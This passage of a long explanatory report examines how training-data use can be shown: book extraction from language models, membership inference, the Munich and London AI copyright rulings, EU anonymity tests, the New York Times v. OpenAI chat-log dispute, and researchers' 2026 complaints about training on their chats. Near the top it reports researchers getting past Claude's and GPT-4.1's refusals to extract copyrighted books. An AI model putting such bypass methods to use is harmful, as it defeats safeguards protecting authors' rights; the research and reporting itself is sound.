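| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers had to get past their safeguards. The settings also differed between models, and each figure comes from a single run, so the table is not a ranking of how much each model has memorised. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, though Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

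GPT-4.1's low figure, 4.0%, is the most relevant one for absence claims. The model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from the books. The original figure was therefore low partly because of refusals, which show that a safeguard is working but not that the text is absent from the weights.

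The researchers recovered nothing from *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. The publication date explains that result. They got the same result for *The Duchess War*, which dates from 2012 and is in Books3, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether that book is absent from the models or the method missed it.

The developers could find out more by running the calculation on their own weights, before any filter acts, for any book that an author names. The chat logs at issue between the *New York Times* and OpenAI cannot replace this test because they record only what users happened to receive.

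### Guessing what was in the training set

An author may care more about whether the developer used her book at all than about what the model contains. Membership inference is a way to test for such use by examining the model's behaviour. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise differences between a classifier's predictions on its training examples and its predictions on other examples. For a given record, such as a patient's hospital discharge, the second model predicts whether the record was in the classifier's training set.

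A negative result is weak evidence because training often leaves no trace that such a test can detect. Llama 3.1 trained on *Killer Instinct*, yet the comparison with an unseen book found almost nothing. Cooper and Swanberg's team gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set, and it completed 0.74% of them exactly. For passages written after its training, the rate was 0.04%. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a given passage was in the training set, the model's failure to complete it lowers that chance only to 49.8%.

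Combining many passages, or using a more sensitive score than exact completion, would give a stronger test. It would still miss a book that the model was trained on once and did not retain.

Positive results can also be wrong. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these methods often flag examples that merely resemble something in the training set. They describe a scenario in which an auditor accuses a company in court of using sensitive data, and the company discredits the auditor by demonstrating this error. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that to persuade a court, the accuser must show that the method would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the data. That requires a comparison model trained without the disputed text, but outsiders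 don't know the rest of the training set and can't afford to train another large model.

The length of the text matters for the same reason. When OLMo had to complete only ten tokens, it succeeded with 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-alarm rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to the text being predictable.

Zhang and colleagues recommend three sounder methods: extraction, watermarks in the data, and canaries, which are special strings that an author plants in a text. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random, and later check which string the model assigns the highest probability. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, that string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. All three methods can prove that a developer used a text, but they can't prove that it didn't, because a model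 may not memorize every canary or book it was trained on. Proving that a text wasn't used requires a search of the developer's training data.

### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it trained on. They reached opposite conclusions, partly because they had different evidence.

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), by GEMA's Swiss counterpart SUISA, GEMA established that ChatGPT would output complete lyrics when given very simple prompts. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court I concluded from this that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports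 that the court treated this memorisation as reproduction under copyright law.

OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted the exception for copies made while preparing training data, but not for training that leaves the lyrics in the model. The court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed another claim, which Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes as a complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the original authors.

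Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Before the High Court ruled on 4 November, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Blocking a prompt changes what users can get from the model but does not change its weights.

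The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by offering the model for download. Getty argued that the model counted as one because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge rejected this. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes the passage in which she accepted that training on Getty's works had altered the weights, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". She held that an infringing copy could be intangible, as a model is, but had to have contained a copy at some point.

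| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty Images v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works and model | Lyrics of nine songs; GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Photographs; Stable Diffusion |
| Technical finding | The weights contain the lyrics in reproducible form | The weights do not store the photographs and never did |
| Evidence | Near-complete or complete lyrics from simple prompts | Evidence of use in training; Getty did not claim that the model stored its works |
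| Meaning of "copy" | Memorised text in the weights is a reproduction, and so is the output | An article that stores, or has stored, the work; learning from the work is not enough |
| Latest known status | Pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in June 2026 | Appeal pending in May 2026 |

The London finding is weaker evidence about memorisation than it may seem. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never said the model stored its photographs. The parties therefore didn't dispute whether a thorough search would find any, and the finding doesn't show that a search would find none. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge also noted evidence that Stability had used Getty's works in training. This is consistent with her finding, since a model can train on a photograph without memorising it.

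The Munich finding rests on stronger evidence than the Getty finding, because the models output the lyrics. It covers nine songs and two models, and does not show whether those models memorised other songs. The two findings of fact are compatible, because one image model may have stored none of Getty's photographs while two language models stored famous lyrics.

The legal disagreement is over what it means for a model to contain a work. Defendants often point out that no part of the weights corresponds to a page or a line. Hayes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, say in a note that models do not contain copies of their training data in the ordinary sense of stored bits. Cooper and Lemley's team reply that text a model can reproduce must be encoded in its weights, since it has nowhere else to come from. Both statements can be true, and computer science can't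 settle whether such an encoding is legally a "copy". The Munich court decided that it is. The London judge reasoned from the premise that the model stored no works, so a claimant who could extract a photograph from a model would be bringing a different case.

American courts have faced the same gap in the evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two June 2025 judgments, in cases authors brought against Anthropic and Meta, the judges found no compelling evidence that the models could output infringing copies of the authors' books. By the comparison test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, one of the books in the Meta case. The court ruled against the authors on the evidence they had presented, which showed less memorised text than the weights contained.

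### Personal data and the claim of anonymity

Developers face a similar question under EU data protection law. If a model contains personal data, the law applies to the model itself, and people may be able to demand that the developer correct or delete their data. Those duties do not apply if the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test for anonymity in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

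According to the EDPB, authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to qualify, the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the probability that someone would obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

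The developer has to document its claim. The EDPB expects to see any data protection impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, and a record of what the developer did to keep personal data out of the training set and the model. It also expects evidence of how well the model resists known attacks, including extraction and membership inference, with details of who tested it, when, how and with what results. If the documents do not support the claim, an authority can find that the developer did not meet its duty to demonstrate compliance.

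The opinion does not specify what number would be insignificant, which depends on how many people use the model. If one in a million queries of a certain kind produces a private person's address, a tester who tries 10,000 such queries has a 1% chance of seeing it. Ten million such queries from the public would produce it about ten times.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that large language models store no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the law. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, and the authority held that these fragments no longer carry information about an identifiable person. People could still exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The authority knew of extraction attacks but doubted that they made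 the data in a model identifiable in the legal sense, given the effort they can require.

The argument from tokens is hard to reconcile with the experiments on books. Llama 3.1 70B also learned Harry Potter as tokens and numerical relationships, yet it can reproduce almost the entire novel. The argument from effort is stronger. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, as famous novels do, and a private person's address may appear only once. A developer can measure the probability that someone could extract the address with reasonable effort. The EDPB's test requires the developer to show that this probability is insignificant, whereas on the Hamburg view the model falls outside the law without that measurement.

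## New York Times v. OpenAI: who may search the chat logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave users passages from its articles word for word. OpenAI replied in a post the next month that such copying was "a rare bug". That is a claim that users seldom received such passages, and the evidence for or against it is in OpenAI's records of their conversations. In late 2025 the two sides fought over who would search those records. OpenAI wanted to run the search itself and hand over the matches, while the *Times* wanted every conversation in an agreed sample.

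A federal court in New York is hearing the case together with lawsuits by other news publishers, including the Daily News papers, the Intercept and Ziff Davis. Court papers call them the News Plaintiffs.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI answered that it could not readily search for them. It compresses old conversations for storage, and only a few details of each, such as its date, remain searchable. OpenAI would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of the *New York Times*, so the parties agreed to work from a sample.

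The parties then argued about the size of the sample. According to a November 2025 court filing (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers proposed a method in May 2025 that would have covered more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted OpenAI's number. In August they selected the conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but not the text. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the result as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

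A sample of that size can measure quite rare events. If ChatGPT reproduces an article once in a million conversations, 20 million should contain about 20 cases. But if it does so once in 100 million, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none.

In October 2025 the parties disagreed about whether OpenAI had agreed to produce the whole sample. OpenAI said it had always meant to search the sample and hand over what was relevant. The publishers said it had promised the whole sample and was breaking that promise. They asked the court to order full production. OpenAI offered several kinds of targeted search, including n-gram matching, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that also appear in an article. The publishers refused, partly because negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking.

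Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, sided with the publishers. Her *Order* of 7 November 2025 directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, whether or not it had agreed to do so. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused. She pointed out that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the entire sample, which made little sense if it never intended to produce all of it.

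### Relevance, privacy and proportion

In July 2025 the publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant outputs, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. OpenAI used this estimate to argue that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case.

In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) denied conceding any such thing. They said OpenAI's own research showed that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of information newspapers publish. OpenAI (2025) replied two days later that the percentages referred to conversations classified as seeking information, and that asking how to poach an egg does not make a conversation relevant to a newspaper's lawsuit. Even so, 14% to 24% of the sample would be 2.8 to 4.8 million conversations.

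The two estimates are so far apart because the lower one covers outputs that contain or use the publishers' articles, while the higher one is closer to a count of conversations that might replace reading a newspaper. Those conversations could matter because OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Someone who gets the news from ChatGPT may stop visiting a newspaper's website even if ChatGPT never copies a sentence, and a search for the text of articles would not find their conversations. According to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, Wang accepted that logs without any copied text are relevant to fair use.

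The publishers argued that users' privacy was protected because OpenAI was de-identifying the logs and a protective order would restrict them to a small group of people bound to keep them confidential. OpenAI answered that its de-identification was not designed to remove private content such as medical details, source code or trading strategies. It noted that in 2006, after AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, two *Times* reporters identified one of them. It also argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. Wang held that OpenAI had not explained why the protections were inadequate.

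American courts must also weigh the burden of producing evidence against the needs of the case. OpenAI complained that Wang's order did not mention this requirement. The company cited *Nichols v. Noom*, a case about an automated weight-loss coach, in which the judge had ordered a keyword search instead of giving the plaintiffs the chats of all 2,500 users in dispute. OpenAI also noted that the *Times* had called a request for 82,150 logs of the newspaper's own use of AI too burdensome.

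Wang had relied on *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which a California court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to produce that sample unfiltered, so the court never had to decide whether a company could filter a sample before producing it. The publishers answered that OpenAI itself had called *Concord* the most pertinent case when the parties were arguing about the size of the sample.

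District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that forgiving standard, he did not have to decide whether OpenAI's searches would have found the relevant logs. Jones Walker reports that he called users' privacy interests sincere but thought the reduced sample, the de-identification and the protective order were sufficient safeguards. He also distinguished a case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

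OpenAI's argument relied heavily on there being a less intrusive method. Stein responded that OpenAI had cited no case requiring "the least burdensome discovery possible", according to a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026). The courts therefore decided who could search the logs without determining how good OpenAI's search would have been.

### What the logs have shown

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put that at over a thousand per log and called the data unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which hampers their searches. A search for "nytimes.com" cannot find a conversation from which a privacy tool has deleted that address, so redactions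 that protect users can also lower recall.

The best-known result so far comes from a brief of 23 October 2026, in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026), a summary on a site that tracks copyright cases, describes the brief. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

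Twenty-four cases in 20 million is about one in 830,000 conversations. Allowing only for chance variation in the sample, the true rate could be roughly 15 to 36 per 20 million. The publishers had earlier estimated 200 to 1,200, but that estimate covered all relevant outputs, which might include close paraphrases as well as verbatim copies. The expert's search may also have missed some reproductions. If it found only half, the sample contains 48.

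Both sides can use the figure of 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations. It supports OpenAI's claim that copying is rare in ordinary use. But OpenAI has kept tens of billions of conversations, and the same rate would produce about 12,000 verbatim copies in every 10 billion. The conversations without copies, which OpenAI had called irrelevant, also matter because its claim that copying is rare depends on the total of 20 million. OpenAI could have stated that total without handing over any logs, but the publishers could not then have checked the count of 24.

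The publishers argue that the sample is unreliable. In July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from using it, and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial and systematic copying. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected. By their account, it replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, despite a 2025 order to preserve them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages, including their articles.

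The lost conversations are unlikely to change the verbatim count much unless they were very unusual. At the ordinary rate, a tenth of the sample would contain two or three verbatim copies. If the rate among the lost conversations were ten times as high, the total would roughly double. For the total to reach 1,000, the rate would have to be about 400 times as high. The loss could matter more for measuring how often ChatGPT drew on live articles, because the publishers say those are the conversations that are missing.

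The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, swore in a declaration that the company would have to design a custom system to search its chat logs for particular text. The publishers questioned him under oath in January 2026, and Wang (2026) gave them more time to question him after finding that he had not been sufficiently prepared. They now say that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, and had built search tools for Giraffe, an internal project on copied text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text. Those logs could contain more copied text than later ones, because the filter was meant to reduce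 how much of it users received.

OpenAI told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It also said the publishers want to avoid having to prove their case (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). OpenAI had earlier told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different, though closely related, question, and that the older collections of chats were not representative. The public version of Monaco's testimony is largely redacted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

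### How an honest search misses things

Even if OpenAI had run its targeted searches in good faith, it would have had to make several choices, each of which could have caused the searches to miss relevant conversations.

Whoever searched the logs would first have had to choose search terms. A search for "New York Times" misses chats in which the user typed "NYT", named only the reporter, or pasted in a headline. Matching against the text of articles avoids that problem but misses paraphrase, because ChatGPT could report every fact in an investigation, in the same order, without repeating eight consecutive words of the article.

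Even for copied text, someone has to decide how long a match must be. Suppose ChatGPT reproduces an 800-word article but changes every twentieth word. The user gets 95% of the article, but the longest identical run is 19 words, so a search for runs of 25 words finds nothing. A search for runs of five words would find the article, but also many stock phrases that someone would have to read through. Near copies caused the same problem in the extraction studies of books.

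The sample ends in November 2024, so it cannot show how often later versions of ChatGPT copied articles. People also tend to stop searching when new searches turn up little that is new, but that is a poor sign of completeness if all the searches use the same vocabulary.

Small losses at each step of a search add up. If the search terms catch 80% of the relevant conversations, the match length keeps 80% of those, the date limits keep 90%, and reviewers correctly recognise 90% of what remains, the search finds only 52% of the relevant conversations, assuming the losses are independent.

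People are also bad at noticing what they have missed. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers who were using a database of about 40,000 documents to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. They worked with paralegals experienced at searching and revised each search until they were satisfied. They believed they had reached 75%, but on average they had found about 20%.

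Blair and Maron discovered this by drawing random samples from parts of the database that the searches had not retrieved but seemed likely to hold relevant documents. They mixed these samples in with ordinary results, so the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. Much of the searches' failure came from differences in vocabulary. The case concerned an accident, but many of the documents called it an "incident", a "situation" or a "problem", and people who might have been to blame tended to use the milder words. About 79% of the documents the lawyers retrieved were relevant, which probably made the lawyers overconfident.

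The 20% figure doesn't apply directly to the ChatGPT logs, because search methods have improved since 1985 and matching an article's exact text depends much less on guessing the right words. The finding that the lawyers were overconfident applies more generally. They had every reason to find the documents, but they couldn't tell from their results how many they had missed.

### Reading what the search threw away

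The usual remedy for that overconfidence is an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the documents the search discarded and counts the relevant ones. If there are none, the rule for zero successes in n trials gives an upper limit on how many relevant documents the search missed.

Suppose a search of 20 million logs returns 50,000, and reviewers read 3,000 of the remaining 19.95 million and find nothing relevant. By the rule of three, the share of relevant logs among those discarded could still be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The search could therefore have missed up to about 20,000 relevant logs.

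Whether that is a good result depends on how many relevant logs the search found. If 40,000 of the 50,000 returned logs are relevant, the search missed at most about a third of all relevant logs (recall of at least 67%). If only 1,000 are relevant, recall could be as low as 5%. Both cases are consistent with reading 3,000 discarded logs and finding no relevant ones.

The test is even weaker at the rates in this dispute. Suppose the sample contains 1,200 relevant logs, the top of the publishers' early estimate, and the search misses them all. Reviewers who read 3,000 discarded logs would still have about an 83% chance of finding none. To show that the search had missed no more than 120 of the 1,200, they would have to read about 490,000 logs without finding a relevant one.

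### When the searcher gains from finding nothing

OpenAI stood to gain if its search found little. A company in that position can get a misleading result without lying, because most choices in a search have several defensible answers. For example, it can require a match of 50 words or of 20, and give a good reason for either.

Suppose there are three reasonable ways to search the logs, each with an independent 80% chance of finding copied articles if there are any. If a company tries all three and reports only the one that found least, the reported search finds copies only when all three do, which happens 51% of the time if copies exist. If there was an even chance beforehand that the logs contained copies, an empty result from a single search chosen in advance would lower that chance to 17%, while an empty result picked from three would lower it only to 33%. Someone who sees only the reported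 search can't tell whether it was chosen in advance or picked from three.

A company that controls its logs can also choose when to search them, and it will tend to run the searches it expects to help its case. The publishers allege that soon after the *Times* sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the newspaper's complaint, although it later told the court that searching chat logs for particular content would require a new system. API logs and ChatGPT conversations are stored separately, so a search of the first does not prove that OpenAI could have searched the second as easily.

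The publishers have the opposite bias, because they gain from finding copies. They might count a shared quotation from a press conference as a copied passage. But their errors are easier to correct, because OpenAI can read any log they cite and explain why it is not a copy. If a search finds nothing, the other side has no log to check, so who does the search matters more when the claim is that something is absent.

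### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for both sides to agree on the search terms. OpenAI pointed out that lawyers routinely do this, and that Wang's own model form for such discussions mentions exchanging keyword lists and hit counts. The publishers would have had to reveal something about which articles and kinds of copying they thought most important. Agreement prevents either side from choosing the terms alone, but both sides may overlook the same wording, so someone still has to check the results for missed logs.

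A court can appoint a neutral expert to run the search. The expert has no reason to prefer an empty result, and could read private conversations without passing them to either side's lawyers. But someone has to pay the expert, who would also need OpenAI's help to understand how it stores and labels its logs. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no document explaining all the fields in the logs. The expert also could not decide whether "relevant" means copied text or any conversation used in place of a newspaper, since that is a legal question.

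Seeded items measure recall directly. The publishers could write test conversations containing copied, lightly altered and paraphrased articles, and a neutral person could hide them among the real logs. The share that OpenAI's search found would be an estimate of its recall. As with locked models, 59 independent test items found without a miss would support a recall of at least 95% for similar conversations. When relevant logs are as rare as they seem to be here, this takes far less work than reading half a million discarded ones. However, test items that are easier to spot than real copies will make the search look better than it is, and OpenAI must not be able to recognise them by their dates or format. Someone must also remove the test items afterwards so that nobody mistakes them for evidence.

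The court chose full access under a protective order. This lets the publishers run searches that OpenAI would not have thought of or wanted, without disclosing their search terms. Comparing both sides' results also gives an estimate of how many copies the searches missed, which neither side could make alone. For example, if OpenAI's expert found 24 copies and the publishers' expert found 20, with 16 in common, OpenAI's expert would have found 80% of the publishers' copies. That suggests OpenAI's expert found about 80% of all copies, for a total of about 30. If the two searches tend to miss the same conversations, the true total is higher.

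The privacy risk falls mainly on ChatGPT's users, who are not parties to the case and whose conversations may still contain sensitive details after de-identification. The number of people with access can also grow. OpenAI reported that other plaintiffs asked to inspect the same 20 million logs after Wang's order. A company can also keep some control over a search after it grants access. The publishers searched OpenAI's training data in a secure room that OpenAI ran, and they complained that its engineers had shut down searches and, in November 2024, erased programs and results from one of the machines.

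If the only question had been how often ChatGPT copied articles, OpenAI could probably have answered it with a text-matching search that the publishers had secretly seeded with test cases, and far fewer people's conversations would have left the company. Assessing market harm requires reading conversations that no text search would select, but it doesn't obviously require 20 million of them. A random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the share of conversations that replace a newspaper to within about one percentage point. But by late 2025 the publishers did not trust OpenAI to search the agreed logs in the agreed way, which either plan would have required.

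## Researchers who asked whether their chats had trained a model

In the newspapers' case, most of the disputed conversations still exist, and a court could order OpenAI to hand them over. Between August and October 2026, scientists in three other disputes asked whether a company had trained a model on their chats, which is harder to check. They had discussed unpublished research with a commercial AI model, and the company behind it then announced a closely related result. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued denials, but the denials differ in what they cover, and outsiders can't verify any of them.

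### Drafts in Codex and a proof from OpenAI

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were studying related equations. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that they worked for almost a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. On 7 September they announced blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced 12 hours later that its own system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

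Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's statement about his dealings with OpenAI before either announcement. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them, he "was told the model did not look up user data". He asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and that he is accusing nobody.

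Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the type of account. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, by default, OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but not on content from business products or the API. It was unclear which type of account Buckmaster had, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

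OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's own timetable. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two famous problems, and it set the model to work on all open problems of similar standing. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages and run code, reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. OpenAI says it learned only afterwards what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved.

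In the same post, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that, although it was unlikely, it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. The denial covers what people and agents looked at during those few days, but any such improvement would have come from training, most of which would have happened earlier.

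A day later OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* that "Dr. Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system "in any way, including training", Smithsonian Magazine reports. Two months before 9 September is early July, so the statement covers the August breakthrough but not the drafts from earlier in the year, Alpöge's prompts, or anything either man typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's two statements are consistent if its remaining doubt concerned only those. If the doubt had also covered the summer, OpenAI must have learned something overnight. The quoted statement gives no reason for the two-month limit. OpenAI may have stopped adding users' chats to this model's training data before July, which would exclude all later chats without a search.

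OpenAI says it offered to let the two mathematicians see all of its prompts and, later, the proof. The prompts could show whether someone at OpenAI had typed in the pair's ideas, but not what the model had learned in training. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denied at a press briefing that anyone there had typed them in. The prompts became more complicated as the work went on, because staff gave the agents the system's earlier proof about the Euler equations and used Codex to gather the best ideas from each group. A checker would also need the agents' messages, and perhaps a replay of the run, to confirm that those ideas came from the agents.

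OpenAI also pointed out that the proofs differ. The Euler theorems differ too, since OpenAI's agents proved blow-up without an outside force. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck's claim that the two Euler proofs use totally different methods, but adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. The differences are good evidence that OpenAI didn't copy the Euler proof, but weaker evidence about where the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof came from.

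### "That did not happen"

OpenAI had faced the same question a month earlier. On 1 August it announced that its model Astra had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if reorderings of a finite set can approximate every finite part of it as closely as one likes. For about 27 years, nobody had known whether every group was sofic.

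Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, and Gábor Kun had published one of the approaches the proof builds on. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on extensions of that approach. Soon after the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke answered, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the exchange.

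Thom had switched off training on his chats on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. The setting applies to new conversations, so it did not protect the earlier ones. OpenAI's policy also lets the company train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even when training is switched off. Whether OpenAI could train on the colleague's chats depended on the colleague's own settings.

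Sellke's "that" could refer to the training, the access or both. Thom argues that it must have meant the access, because nobody could categorically deny the training without inspecting OpenAI's training data. After OpenAI admitted doubt about Buckmaster's data, Thom called the answer he had received "plainly dishonest".

Thom's narrower complaint is convincing. He had asked about two different things, and Sellke gave one answer for both with no reasons. Dishonesty is harder to establish, because Sellke would have to have known that the answer was false or that nobody had checked. If OpenAI had closed Astra's training data before Thom's conversations began, both parts of the denial would be true, and nobody would have needed to read his chats to know it. OpenAI could support that explanation by publishing the date it closed the data. Thom has asked the company to disclose the basis for its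 answer. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September.

### Enzymes in jumbo phages

The third dispute began on 23 September, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new family of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Irish Times*, describes the work. Anthropic's scientists gave AI agents five examples of such enzymes and had them search databases containing billions of gene sequences. The agents found new candidates in jumbo phages, a kind of virus that infects bacteria, each close to an array of genes for RNA molecules. Anthropic named them array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, and said its AI had taken the first steps of a discovery on its own.

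Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He calls them "jumbotrons" and has not yet published on them. He and his colleagues had used Claude for three years to write code, draft manuscripts and do other tasks. He had given it a draft of his dissertation and a manuscript about jumbotrons, and his team had shared an unpublished analysis that helped them identify the RNA genes. The *New York Times* reviewed messages, figures and other materials that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. What Mestre shared is therefore fairly well documented, but the article doesn't give his account type or data settings.

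Anthropic replied on 27 September that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It added that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

The claim about publication is compatible with everything Mestre says, since his work was unpublished. The claim about training is the broadest in the three disputes. It covers every user, whatever their settings, so a single transcript in the training data would disprove it. But Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would start training on the chats of consumer users who had not opted out. A reader therefore needs to know which version of Claude the statement covers, and whether "transcripts" includes summaries, ratings or exercises that Anthropic made from them.

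### Four routes from a chat to a result

A user's ideas can reach a company's research by several routes. An employee can read the chat, or an AI system can look it up while working on the problem. The company can also train a model on the text of the chat, perhaps with the names removed, or on something it derived from the chat. The table shows how each denial treats these routes.

| Route | OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, 8 September | OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, 9 September | OpenAI to Thom | Anthropic on ARTs |
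|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read the chats | Denied | Denied for Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts | Not mentioned | Denied for the molecular biology team |
| The system looked them up | Denied | Denied for the same prompts | Denied | Not mentioned |
| Training on the text | Not ruled out if de-identified | Denied for the same prompts | Unclear | Denied for all users |
| Training on derived data | Not ruled out, but "unlikely" | Denied for the same prompts | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "transcripts" |

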